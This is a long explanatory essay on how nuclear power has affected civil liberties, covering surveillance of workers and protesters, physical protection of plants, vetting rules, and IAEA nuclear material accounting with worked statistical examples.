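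The news magazine Der Spiegel exposed the operation in early 1977, and the government had to concede that the suspicion had not held up. Maihofer resigned in June 1978. Jungle World presents his resignation as the consequence of the affair, but by then the failed police search for a kidnapped industrialist, Hanns Martin Schleyer, had damaged him as well. A Bundestag committee later investigated bugging by official services and other wiretapping affairs. Some in parliament were concerned with more than the bugging, and one written question asked why the government had done nothing about unlawful conduct by Der Spiegel and by Günther Nollau, a former head of the intelligence service, in the Traube case. Traube became one of Germany's best-known opponents of nuclear power.

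Of the events after 1975, this one comes closest to what Ayres described. Officials thought the possible harm was so great that, on thin evidence, they set aside an ordinary protection for someone who turned out to be innocent. At the time, Germany had only a pilot reprocessing plant and an unfinished breeder. Flowers expected surveillance to grow with the stock of plutonium, but in this case one manager's access was enough to prompt it.

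It is less clear how far nuclear power was the cause. West Germany was in the middle of a terrorist campaign, and the Verfassungsschutz would have taken an interest in Klein's contacts whatever they did for a living. Traube's profession probably explains the break-in better than it explains the agency's interest in him. The agency might have watched a bank manager who had met Klein, but it seems much less likely that it would have broken into the manager's house with a minister's approval and no warrant.

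### A plutonium economy in three countries

Ayres's forecast for the United States was never properly tested. In 1975 the NRC decided to assess safeguards fully before allowing wide use of plutonium fuel. In a statement on the spread of nuclear weapons on 28 October 1976, recorded in the annual report of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), President Ford said that reprocessing and recycling should halt. President Carter extended the halt the next year. President Reagan lifted it, but few companies returned.

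Barton (1981), in *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency*, blamed high interest rates, long regulatory delays and slower growth in electricity demand for holding back nuclear power in general. A warning has not failed if it helps prevent what it predicts, but the critics' worries about liberty probably played a small part in preventing it. *The Non-State Adversary* concluded that arguments about liberty mostly reinforced positions that people already held on plutonium. The forecast may still be tested, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the government to offer surplus weapons plutonium to companies as reactor fuel.

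West Germany stopped too. Its electricity companies abandoned a full-scale reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, Bavaria, in 1989, and the breeder reactor at Kalkar never started up.

Britain, France and Japan are better tests because all three went ahead with plutonium separation. Britain separated plutonium until 2022 but used very little of it, and the stock remains at Sellafield. France comes closest to what the critics had in mind. It separates roughly ten tonnes of plutonium a year at La Hague on the Channel coast, sends it by road to a fuel factory in the south, and burns the fuel in about twenty ordinary reactors. Japan owns about 45 tonnes, most of it stored in Britain and France. It began building a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in 1993, but the operator has postponed completion more than two dozen times.

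None of this matches the scale that alarmed people in 1975. *The Non-State Adversary* reported American projections that included 1,170 tonnes of plutonium shipments in 2000. France's traffic is tiny by comparison, even allowing for material counted on more than one journey. The French record is therefore good evidence about a plutonium industry with a few sites and a few thousand workers, but much weaker evidence about a country in which a million people handle plutonium.

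### Workers and guards

The prediction that employers would investigate workers came true even without a plutonium economy. In March 1977, mainly to prevent sabotage, the NRC proposed full background investigations for 4,000 employees at 63 private reactors and simpler checks for another 2,000. On this point, critics of reactors in general were more accurate than those who worried only about plutonium.

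Japan is a partial exception. For decades it ran reactors and stored separated plutonium without compulsory background checks on its nuclear workers, largely because officials were wary of intruding on privacy. Its regulator introduced checks only after the Fukushima accident. American experts thought Japan's earlier approach lax, and they may have been right. But a government that holds plutonium can evidently accept a little more risk in order to vet its workers less, which several of the critics thought impossible. How much vetting burdens workers depends on what the examiners ask, which varies a great deal between countries.

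Nuclear plants also got the armed guards that critics had predicted. *Tougher security at N-plants*, a newspaper report of February 1977, describes an NRC order that required every American nuclear power plant to be able to hold off several trained attackers with automatic weapons. Guards could shoot to kill, and the NRC would shut down any plant that did not comply. An official put the cost at about $2 million for each of 69 plants, or some $138 million in all. In Britain, a 1976 law let the Atomic Energy Authority's constables carry firearms routinely, which most British police officers still don't do. Their successor, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, has more than a thousand officers and can act up to five kilometres outside a nuclear site. France stations special platoons of gendarmes at its reactors.

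The effect on most people is slight. The danger is greater for anyone who comes too close to a guarded site, and Barton noted that guards could use deadly force after a misunderstanding with an innocent visitor. It also matters who controls the guards. Until 2005 the British constables answered to the Atomic Energy Authority, one of the organisations whose property they protected. Parliament then gave the new force a separate police authority, which was a real improvement but came nearly thirty years after the constables were armed.

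### Informers and protesters

The record on surveillance of outsiders is mixed. Some of it started long before anyone was worried about stolen plutonium. In *Der Vision atomtechnischer Verheißungen gefolgt*, Gleitsmann (2011) found from local archives that when villagers near Karlsruhe objected to a planned research reactor in 1956, the authorities held public meetings to reassure them and sent police informers to sit in the audience. The villagers wanted proof that the site was safe, and some boycotted the 1957 federal election because they felt that politicians did not take them seriously. The informers can't have had much to do with physical security, since there was no reactor to sabotage yet, but officials found it useful to know what opponents were saying.

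Later protests were much larger and sometimes violent. In July 1977 a police grenade killed Vital Michalon, a young teacher, at a demonstration against the Superphénix breeder reactor at Creys-Malville in France. *The Non-State Adversary*, written the same year, describes bombings that damaged nuclear property in Europe and violent clashes with the police at German building sites. The police therefore had some real attacks to prevent, but they were also dealing with large crowds of people who were doing nothing illegal.

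The courts sometimes ruled against the government, contrary to what Ayres and Roßnagel expected. In 1981 officials responded to protests against nuclear power by banning demonstrations across a wide area around the reactor site at Brokdorf, in northern Germany. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1985 that the ban had gone too far. The decision gave German demonstrators more legal protection than they had before, and German lawyers still treat it as the foundation of the right to assemble.

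Surveillance of opponents has continued in France. The government wants to bury nuclear waste at Bure, in the east of the country, and from 2017 investigators in a criminal case about protests there intercepted tens of thousands of calls and messages. Most of the people recorded in the files had not damaged property, though a few of the protesters had. The waste store had not been built, so there was no plutonium at Bure to steal.

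Not all of this can be attributed to nuclear technology. Mark Kennedy, a British undercover policeman, spent years among environmental activists, including a group that planned to occupy a coal-fired power station at Ratcliffe-on-Soar, where there was no bomb material to protect. The case against some of the group collapsed in 2011 after his role came out. Dyk and his colleagues proposed testing whether the same invasion would happen anyway. Because the police also infiltrate determined protest movements at ordinary industrial sites, much of the nuclear record fails that test. The Traube affair is easier to attribute to nuclear technology than Karlsruhe or Bure.

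### The search that never came

No government has searched a city house by house for stolen plutonium or imposed martial law to recover it. The absence of a plutonium economy could explain this in the United States, but not in France, which has moved plutonium on public roads for decades.

But Ayres was predicting what would happen after a theft, and there is no publicly known case of thieves taking enough plutonium for a bomb from a civilian plant in any of these countries. *The Non-State Adversary* counted 288 threats or violent incidents at American nuclear sites and offices between 1969 and 1975. Of these, 240 were bomb threats, and the rest were bombings, fires and break-ins, including failed attempts. There were also 38 hoaxes in which people falsely claimed to have a nuclear device or radioactive material.

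Critics expected a plutonium industry to suffer a serious theft, but this has not happened so far, even in the countries that built one. Their prediction that a government would respond to such a theft with mass searches is untested but still quite plausible. Barton thought in 1981 that a credible message about a hidden bomb could lead to searches, intensive surveillance, detention and interrogation. He suggested that courts would allow these measures because the material would most likely come from a military programme or from abroad, which would let the government invoke national security.

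By then Barton had moved away from the debate he had contributed to six years earlier. He thought accidents would raise practically no special problems for civil liberties, and cited Three Mile Island, the American reactor that partly melted down in 1979, where the state governor was so worried about alarming people that he refused to declare an emergency. He did not expect plutonium recycling to be the issue for at least another decade, and was more concerned about terrorism in general. Shattuck (1981), a civil liberties lawyer, agreed that nuclear power belonged to a larger "national security state", in which officials protect rights less once they classify something as a security matter. One of his examples was the Supreme Court's approval of measures against Japanese Americans in the Second World War.

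The critics' predictions have mostly proved correct. They expected limits on surveillance to give way after the first disaster, and many did in the United States after the attacks of September 2001, when the government gained far wider surveillance powers. The critics were right about how governments respond to an attack, but they had expected nuclear material to be the reason for it, and the attackers used knives and passenger planes.

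Flowers's warning about dependence has had the least chance to come true. Britain never relied on plutonium for its electricity. France gets only about a tenth of its nuclear electricity from plutonium and could replace that fuel with ordinary uranium, so a French government faced with an intolerable demand for surveillance could give up recycling and maintain the electricity supply.

### What secrecy can hide

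Defenders of nuclear power can answer Jungk by pointing to France, which gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and still has contested elections, a critical press and large demonstrations. Britain and Japan are not police states either. In the 1970s, defenders argued that companies had managed safeguards for decades, that nobody had to take a job in a plutonium plant, and that the theft of nerve gas from an army depot would pose the same dilemma. They said a democracy can't remove every such danger and, like Korff, gave dams as an example.

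This reply seems decisive against Jungk's strongest claim, that a nuclear industry must turn a free state into an authoritarian one. It is weaker against Ayres or Roßnagel, who feared that particular people would lose particular protections. That can happen in a country with free elections, where the intelligence service may still bug somebody's living room. In *Responses*, Bradford (1981), then an NRC commissioner, complained two hours into a conference on the subject that nobody had offered a working definition of "civil liberties", and pointed out that constitutional rights differ from statutory rights and from liberty in general. Much of the disagreement between the defenders and the critics comes from their different definitions. Nuclear power did almost no harm to civil liberties if the term covers only elections and a free press, but it did some harm, mostly to workers and activists,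 if the term also covers fair treatment at work and privacy from informers.

The critics answer that nobody knows how much surveillance nuclear power brought, because the people who carry it out also decide what the public may learn about it. *The Setting* describes a "shroud of secrecy" that makes public debate impossible. Ayres observed that a government can keep a wiretap secret forever if it never asked for a warrant. Germans know about Operation Müll only because someone leaked the documents. A single known case suggests about ten such operations if one in ten comes to light, but only two if half do. The known cases alone do not show which figure is closer to the truth.

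That is a fair objection to treating a short list of scandals as complete. But a curfew or a search of every house in Lyon would be hard to hide, so secrecy can't explain the lack of evidence for the more dramatic predictions. Secrecy also doesn't reliably last. By 1981, Barton wrote, the investigations that followed Watergate had made much more information available about American policing and intelligence. A programme against hundreds of thousands of people would have needed many staff and left many files, some of which would probably have surfaced over fifty years. If anything remains hidden, it is most likely a number of smaller operations like the one against Traube, perhaps a large number.

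Secrecy also makes it hard for people to object to nuclear shipments through their towns, because they are not allowed to hear about them. In February 2003 Greenpeace activists stopped a lorry carrying plutonium in Chalon-sur-Saône, a town in Burgundy, to show how easily they could predict its route. That summer the French government extended defence secrecy to the protection of nuclear materials, including their transport. The timetable would certainly be useful to a thief, but the people of Chalon also have a reason to know what passes through their town.

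## Why does stronger protection mean watching the people inside?

American nuclear companies investigated their workers even though the country never built a plutonium economy. Part of the reason is technical, since fences, alarms and armed guards can make a site very hard for outsiders to attack but do little to stop someone who works there.

### Detect, delay, respond

Protecting a site is a race against the intruder. Sensors detect the intruder, walls and locks cause delay, and guards try to arrive before the intruder has finished. A training text, Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), measures how effective a site's protection is by

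$$P_E = P_I \times P_N$$

$P_I$ is the probability of interruption, the chance that sensors detect the attackers in time for guards to reach them. $P_N$ is the probability of neutralisation, the chance that the guards then capture, kill or drive off the attackers.

Suppose a thief has to cross a fence, force a door and open a vault, and the guards need five minutes to arrive. A sensor on the fence detects 80% of intruders, when they still have eight minutes of work left. A sensor on the door detects 75% of the rest, with six minutes left. A sensor on the vault goes off with three minutes left, which is too late for the guards to arrive in time. The probability that an intruder gets past both useful sensors is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the probability of interruption, $P_I$, is 0.95. If the guards win nine fights out of ten, the system's overall effectiveness, $P_E$, is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and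 about one attack in seven succeeds.

To raise this to 0.99, the site would need about 0.995 on each factor. One more early sensor that catches 90% of intruders would raise $P_I$ enough by cutting the misses from 5% to 0.5%. The guards would have to go from losing one fight in ten to one in two hundred, which is probably much harder. Attackers can choose their route, so Sandia rates a whole site by its weakest path, which for a thief includes the way out.

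Real attacks are too rare to supply these probabilities, so analysts simulate them. In 2025 a contractor for Sandia built a computer model of the Monticello nuclear plant in Minnesota and ran attack scenarios written by the plant's owner, typically 250 times each. The program works out a probability for each small event, such as whether a guard notices someone hiding or whether a shot hits. Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Nuclear Security*, then estimate effectiveness from the number of runs $n$ and the number the guards win:

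$$P_E \approx \frac{\text{wins}}{n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Guards who win all 250 runs score only 96.8%. They would need 2,500 straight wins to score 99%, and no number of wins would give them 100%. The formula is deliberately cautious, but it measures only how guards do against scenarios that somebody thought of. The study did not address how likely an attack is.

### Choosing the enemy

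Regulators decide which attackers the guards must be able to beat. They set this out in a design basis threat, which describes the attack a site is required to withstand, including the number of attackers and what they can do. The United States has one for sabotage that would release radioactivity and another for theft of nuclear material. The fifteen trained men in the study that Ayres quoted were an early proposal for such a threat.

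A design basis threat also implies which attacks a site doesn't have to withstand. The American one focuses on attackers who don't work for a state, so a power company isn't expected to hold off a foreign army.

The NRC's security rules require "high assurance" of protection. In 2016 the commissioners decided that this meant the same as the "reasonable assurance" they require for safety, and that nobody should apply the rules with a "zero risk" mentality. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed putting "reasonable assurance" into the security rules themselves. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the expected date of the final version.

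After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered nuclear plants to improve their security. The Federal Register (2009), the US government's official journal, records that the plants added patrols, guards and barriers, and also investigated their employees more thoroughly. Stronger protection therefore included more monitoring of staff.

The NRC is loosening the standard in 2026. Its June proposal would drop the fixed minimum of ten armed responders at each reactor site and cut the annual rate of random drug tests for most plant employees from 50% to 25%. In April the commissioners had already voted to spend about half as much on security inspections, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports a drop in routine inspection from 287 hours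 a year to between 149 and 170. The purpose is to save money rather than to protect workers' privacy, and the NRC expects the June proposal to save between $561 million and about $1 billion over 30 years. But the changes show that a government can decide it has been monitoring people more than it needs to.

### Someone with a badge

In the vault example, an insider who switches off the fence sensor reduces $P_I$ from 0.95 to 0.75. The site's effectiveness falls to 0.675, so attackers succeed about one time in three instead of one in seven. An insider acting alone may not have to switch off anything, because the fence and door sensors are there to detect intruders, and an employee is allowed inside.

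Sandia includes an insider in every design basis threat. It explains that employees have some mix of knowledge, access and authority that usually lets them bypass part of the protection. In 2007 its students used software to analyse attacks from outside but had to work through the insider's options by hand on worksheets.

A site is only as secure as its weakest path, so as the perimeter improves, insiders make up a larger share of the remaining risk. Eventually the easiest route to the vault is through the people who work there, and spending another million dollars on the perimeter adds almost no protection. A manager who wants more protection then has to watch the staff.

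The record of thefts is consistent with this. The nuclear security scholars Bunn and Sagan (2014) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases nobody noticed the material disappear, and Bunn and Sagan think insiders were responsible for those too. Guards and fences may have deterred outsiders who would otherwise have tried, so the record doesn't show that outsiders are harmless.

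Insiders have committed sabotage as well as theft. Bunn and Sagan describe an incident in which explosives went off on the steel lid of a reactor's pressure vessel. They think this and many similar incidents were meant to send a message to management rather than to spread radioactivity. Herr M. gave much the same explanation for his theft at Karlsruhe.

### What the employer learns

American rules show how much a plant may find out about its staff. The main rule for today's power reactors is *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Separate rules cover drug testing. The two-person rule in the last row is common at sensitive sites but is not part of the eCFR's list.

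| Measure | What the employer learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | Identity, three years of jobs, activities while unemployed, full credit record, full criminal record, reputation among people outside the family | Before access; criminal and credit records again every five years, or every three for key jobs |
| Psychological test | Signs of disturbed personality or mental illness, with an interview if the scores are worrying or the job is critical | Before access; every five years for key jobs |
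| Drug and alcohol tests | Recent use of the substances on the list | Before access, then at random |
| Reports by colleagues | Any behaviour that might threaten safety or security | All the time |
| Self-reporting | Arrests, charges and court appearances, but not speeding tickets | As they happen |
| Limited access | Which sensitive areas the worker still needs to enter | At least every 31 days |
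| Two-person rule | Who was with whom during sensitive work | Each time |

The access rule also covers people who could harm the plant remotely by computer, and the screeners who handle everyone else's files. The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons sites, goes further in its Human Reliability Program for sensitive positions. The program's medical assessment includes a physical examination, laboratory tests and a psychiatric evaluation, according to the definitions reproduced on the legal website Lexaris.

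This is a great deal for an employer to know, but the reactor rule doesn't list union membership, contact with reporters or affairs, all of which Kerr-McGee asked about at Cimarron. But the rule also requires applicants to disclose "any information that may be necessary" to judge their trustworthiness, which an employer could interpret quite broadly.

Limited access and the two-person rule intrude much less, because they don't depend on finding out who is dishonest. Limiting access means fewer people could steal anything, so fewer need the strictest vetting. Under the two-person rule, nobody may do certain work alone. Each person must be able to see what the other is doing and know enough to recognise a wrong move. If one worker in a thousand would steal and managers paired people at random, about one pair in a million would consist of two thieves. The rule protects far less if two thieves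 can arrange to share a shift, or if the second person is looking at a phone. It also costs an extra salary whenever one person could have done the job, but it doesn't involve looking into anyone's debts or state of mind.

### A hundred false alarms or three million

The number of false alarms from a screening test depends on how many people take it. Suppose a test catches 90% of would-be attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a workforce of 10,000 with one attacker, it will probably catch the attacker and will flag about 100 innocent people. If a government gave the same test to 300 million people, including 300 attackers, it would catch about 270 of the attackers and flag about 3 million innocent people.

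The test is equally accurate in both cases, but a flagged worker has about a 1 in 110 chance of being the attacker, while a flagged member of the public has about a 1 in 11,000 chance. If each case takes an investigator two days, the company would need one investigator for about a year. The government would need about 27,000 for a year, and would still miss the 30 attackers who passed the test.

A small perimeter therefore makes monitoring workable. It reduces the number of people to check and can raise the proportion of attackers among them. In this example, attackers are a hundred times as common in the workforce as in the population. That assumption is plausible if attackers have to get a job at the plant to do any harm, but much less so if they can work over a network, as a thief of model weights might.

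Even a small programme affects many honest people over time. If the errors are independent, someone who takes this test every year for 30 years has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Under the American rule, an official with reason to doubt a worker's reliability must suspend or end that worker's access while investigating, which leaves a reactor operator unable to do the job.

Managers do best to treat a flag as a reason to check again with a different kind of evidence, because a second test that makes the same mistakes as the first would clear almost none of the people flagged by mistake.

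### Does vetting catch insiders?

There is little evidence that vetting reliably detects people who will steal or sabotage. At Karlsruhe, the official check on M. found nothing.

In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, a long-serving employee of a nuclear plant at Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months. The plant didn't catch him, and the police found the uranium only by accident, when they arrested some of his acquaintances for stealing batteries.

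A Belgian case shows how quickly a background check can go out of date. Ilyass Boughalab passed one in 2009 and worked at the Doel nuclear plant, near Antwerp. He left for Syria in 2012 to fight with an Islamist group. In August 2014, long after he had gone, somebody at Doel opened a valve and drained the lubricating oil from a turbine, shutting down a reactor for months. Investigators never established who did it.

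These cases are weaker evidence against vetting than they seem, because known insiders are mostly people who passed it. Applicants whom vetting stopped never got the chance to steal anything. A company can't measure how many attackers it has turned away without letting some rejected applicants in to see what they do. Vetting may also put people off applying, which leaves no record.

American drug testing has produced much better data, but on a different question. From about 35 years of annual reports, the NRC found that contractors tested positive two to three times as often as plant employees, so it thinks it can test the employees less. Drug use is a reasonable concern in someone who operates a reactor, but it is a poor proxy for wanting to sabotage one, and the data don't show how many users, if any, would have done so.

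The NRC also proposes to drop repeat credit checks because experience has shown that they add little. It still considers a credit check useful when someone first applies, but it thinks updated criminal records and observation by supervisors and colleagues are better at revealing later problems. Companies had therefore been rechecking their workers' finances for years with almost no gain in security. Other checks on the list might turn out to add just as little if somebody examined them as closely.

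The evidence is so thin partly because plants rarely share it. Bunn and Sagan point out that nuclear operators routinely tell each other about safety incidents, through the IAEA and their own international association, but have no comparable system for security incidents. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed account of a theft could help the next thief. But secrecy also means that a plant can keep relying on a check that has already failed elsewhere.

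On this evidence, vetting is useful for catching obvious risks, such as a false identity or a history of violence, but it is a weak basis for trusting any particular person. A manager who needs strong protection against insiders should probably rely more on limited access, paired work and searches at the exit, which work even if the manager has misjudged someone.

### Objections from the workforce

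Workers can fairly complain that their consent isn't free. The American rule forbids a background check without the applicant's signed consent, which the applicant may withdraw at any time. But a plant can deny access to anyone who refuses to sign, and other nuclear companies can see that an applicant withdrew. Someone who has trained for years to run a reactor can't easily take those skills to another industry. The usual reply is that nobody has to work at a nuclear plant, whereas the neighbours never agreed to the danger. That is a good argument for some checks, but it doesn't justify any particular one.

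Drug tests raise a narrower problem, because they can penalise people for what they lawfully do at home. An employer has every right to insist on a sober operator, but a urine test can detect marijuana days after the effects have worn off. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that testing programmes, which nuclear employers must still run, become more complicated as more states allow marijuana.

A better drug test could help both sides. The NRC wants to let plants use saliva tests in all circumstances because 25–30% of the drug-testing violations it records each year are attempts to cheat the test, mostly by handing over something like synthetic urine. Workers normally give a urine sample in private, but a collector can watch someone give saliva without embarrassing anyone. Saliva also tends to reveal only recent use, so the employer learns less about what workers do off duty.

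The duty to report colleagues is harder to defend. Everyone with access must pass an exam on recognising suspicious behaviour and must report "questionable behavior patterns or activities". An unpleasant colleague could fit that description, and so could someone who keeps complaining about a leaking pipe. Workers who lose their access can ask for the file, but the company may remove the name of whoever reported them. But colleagues notice changes that a check every five years would miss, and few people would report anything if their names came out. Much therefore depends on how fairly the company handles a report.

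The rule gives workers some protection against unfair decisions. They can correct mistakes in their records, learn the reasons for a refusal and submit new information. The company must also provide an impartial and independent review, but the reviewers are its own managers, and the worker stays out of the plant until the review ends. A plant might reasonably keep someone away from the controls during a review, but the rule would be fairer if it also guaranteed the worker's pay and a reviewer from outside the company.

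Reducing employers' paperwork can mean more monitoring of workers. The NRC proposes to require fewer repeat checks from companies that use an official monitoring service such as the FBI's Rap Back, which automatically reports new criminal activity by anyone enrolled. Workers would then be monitored continuously instead of being checked every few years. They already have to report their own arrests, so an honest employee would give up little extra information. But an arrest isn't a conviction, and the employer may hear of it before the worker has had a chance to explain.

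Workers may gain most from safer reactor designs. Under the eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for physical protection of licensed activities at commercial nuclear plants* (2026), the owner of a new type of reactor can avoid most of the duty to guard it against sabotage by showing that the attackers in the design basis threat could not cause a serious release of radioactivity, even if no guard or operator did anything to stop them. Staff at such a plant need no psychological test and only minimal guidance on reporting each other. The NRC wants to offer the same terms to reactors licensed under its older rules. Safer designs reduce the need to watch people by reducing the harm they could do. They help much less against theft, because fuel that is safe from sabotage may still be worth stealing.

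## How does nuclear material accounting work, and whom does it watch?

Watching the material is an alternative to watching the staff. Under its safeguards, the IAEA monitors nuclear material to check whether governments keep their promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. The suspect is a government that might secretly build a bomb, rather than an employee like Herr M. at Karlsruhe.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all the material in their peaceful nuclear industry. The five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) have only volunteered some of their plants, and the IAEA chooses which of these to inspect.

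### How the counting works

The company that runs a nuclear plant does most of the accounting. It first divides the plant into material balance areas, where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves and can establish what is inside when they need to (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022). A fuel factory might treat its store as one area and its workshop as another. Staff record each batch that crosses a boundary, in grams of plutonium or uranium, with a code for the reason. The code LA, for "other loss", covers both accidents and theft.

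The national nuclear authority sends the IAEA reports on what nuclear material has moved, what is on hand and whether the figures agree. The IAEA then matches shipments with receipts, so plutonium that leaves one plant should appear in the records of another.

Usually once a year, the plant's staff clean out the equipment and measure everything they have. Inspectors come at the same time or soon afterwards. They don't need to measure every container, because a sample gives them a good chance of finding a false one. The number they need to check is approximately

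$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of containers, $\beta$ is the chance of missing a theft that the inspectors will accept, and $D$ is the number of containers a thief would have to empty. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, and a thief wants 8 kilograms, or four cans. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can have to check 88 of them. For a 50% chance, 32 are enough.

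A careful thief would take 40 grams from every can instead. Inspectors could then discover the theft by checking any can, but only if they could detect a 2% shortfall. They therefore check many containers quickly, for example with radiation detectors, and take samples from a few for precise chemical analysis.

On a routine visit, inspectors have access only to agreed points in the plant and the relevant records. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium and at least a week's notice at most other plants, though they may make some visits unannounced. The rules also cap inspection time. At a plant that handles $L$ kilograms of plutonium a year, and never holds more than that, the limit is $30\sqrt{L}$ person-days a year. For 8,000 kilograms, this is about 2,700 person-days, or nine inspectors working full time. The limit for a sealed store is 50 person-days a year.

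IAEA inspectors spend far less time at most sites. They spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That is an average of about ten days per facility, including travel.

### Material unaccounted for

After measuring everything, the staff compare the result with their books. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

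$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening inventory} + \text{additions} - \text{removals} - \text{closing inventory}$$

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. According to its books, it should have 400 kilograms left. If the staff find only 380, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 20 kilograms.

At an ordinary reactor the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, because the fuel comes in assemblies that can be counted. It is almost never zero at a plant that dissolves spent fuel or presses plutonium powder into pellets. Powder sticks inside the equipment, some material goes out with the waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong. The MUF can also be negative, which means the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

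The IAEA judges how much a loss matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for material wasted during manufacture. The missing 20 kilograms of plutonium in the example would be two and a half significant quantities.

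Time matters as well as quantity. The IAEA estimates that a government with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, and plutonium oxide in one to three weeks. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the goal for detecting a loss of separated plutonium as one month, so inspectors could meet that goal and still be too late to prevent the parts from being made.

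### How much could go missing?

Some measurement errors are random, like those of an unsteady scale, and tend to average out over many weighings. Others are systematic. If a scale always reads slightly high, weighing everything on it again won't remove the error.

The IAEA expects the combined error at a plutonium reprocessing plant to have a standard deviation of 1% of the material in the balance. At a plant handling 8,000 kilograms a year, that is 80 kilograms. Even if nobody took anything, the material unaccounted for (MUF) would differ from zero by more than 80 kilograms in about one year out of three.

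Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a MUF should count as an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of innocent years, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kilograms. A thief who took exactly that much would have an even chance of escaping, since the errors could push the result either way. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

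$$(1.645 + 1.645) \times 80 \approx 263 \text{ kilograms}$$

This is about 33 significant quantities. Taking one would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, credits this criticism to Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1990 Miller calculated a figure of 246 kilograms for Japan's planned plant at Rokkasho. The IAEA had once used the same formula to set a realistic target, but later dropped the target. Lyman suspected that dropping it helped conceal how embarrassing the numbers were.

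He also argued that people had accepted more false alarms at airports since September 2001 and should accept more at plutonium plants. But to have a 95% chance of catching an 8-kilogram loss in this example, inspectors would have to raise an alarm in about 94% of years with no loss, and the plant's managers would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The IAEA now typically allows false alarms in only 1% of cases, and at that rate a loss would have to reach about 318 kilograms for inspectors to have the same 95% chance of catching it. The only real remedy within annual accounting is better measurement, and catching an 8-kilogram loss at that false alarm rate would require cutting the error from 1% to about 0.03%.

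### Shorter balances, seals and cameras

A plant can also draw up its balance more often. In one week the same plant handles about 154 kilograms, so a 1% error is about 1.5 kilograms. By the same calculation, inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kilograms, which is less than one significant quantity.

Measuring all the nuclear material in a large plant takes about a week, so operators can't do it every week and still run the plant. Instead, they estimate how much is in the pipes and tanks while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy. These estimates introduce additional errors.

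Short accounting periods are also less effective against someone who steals slowly. A thief who took 154 grams a week would have 8 kilograms after a year, and no single week would look unusual. Inspectors can add up the weekly results to look for such a loss, but how much they can detect depends on the measurement errors, which in real plants are both random and systematic. If all the errors were random, they would partly cancel out, and inspectors could detect a yearly loss of about 36 kilograms. If all the errors were systematic, they would add up to the original 80 kilograms, and the detectable loss would again be 263 kilograms.

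Once inspectors have measured a container and sealed it, they can rely on that measurement for as long as the seal is intact, which reduces how much they have to measure again. Some seals contain a loop of optical fibre and an electronic circuit that records every opening. Cameras record the store while the inspectors are away, and radiation detectors at the exits can detect plutonium passing through. If a seal is broken or the footage has a gap, inspectors know what to measure again, though neither proves that material is missing.

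To steal plutonium, a government would therefore have to keep the loss below 263 kilograms and also get the material past the cameras and detectors. It might build a hidden pipe to do this, so inspectors compare new plants with their plans while engineers can still see behind the walls.

These methods make safeguards much better than the MUF figure alone suggests, though nobody can say exactly how much. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) concluded that the IAEA still could not confidently detect in time the removal of enough material for many bombs. It argued that governments should stop the spread of uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing. This policy amounts to Spaemann's option of renunciation for part of the industry.

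Lyman's examples from Japan support the critics. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, powder stuck to the inside of the sealed cabinets where staff worked with it. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms. The company measured the powder through the cabinet walls, but the measurement was uncertain by about 15%, or 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out that a bomb's worth was missing. The IAEA wanted the cabinets cut open, but the company refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. The company then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms. Most of the missing plutonium had probably been in the cabinets all along, but for years the inspectors could not confirm this.

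### The leak at Thorp

At Britain's Thorp plant, at Sellafield, the accounts were right but the staff didn't believe them. Thorp dissolved spent fuel in acid and measured the liquid in special tanks. Staff then compared the result with the amount of uranium and plutonium the fuel should have contained.

In the summer of 2004 the difference for one batch of work was 0.59%, slightly outside the normal range of plus or minus 0.45%. The accounting staff were not concerned, according to a US Department of Energy bulletin on the accident. By then a pipe leading to one of the tanks was leaking, and in January 2005 it broke completely. According to Modern Power Systems, the difference reached 3% in March. An independent check confirmed the figure, but staff thought it was an error caused by an unusually complicated batch and carried on. The difference was 3.9% on 13 April 2005 and 9% the next day.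 Managers shut the plant down on 18 April, and the company learned of the leak two days later.

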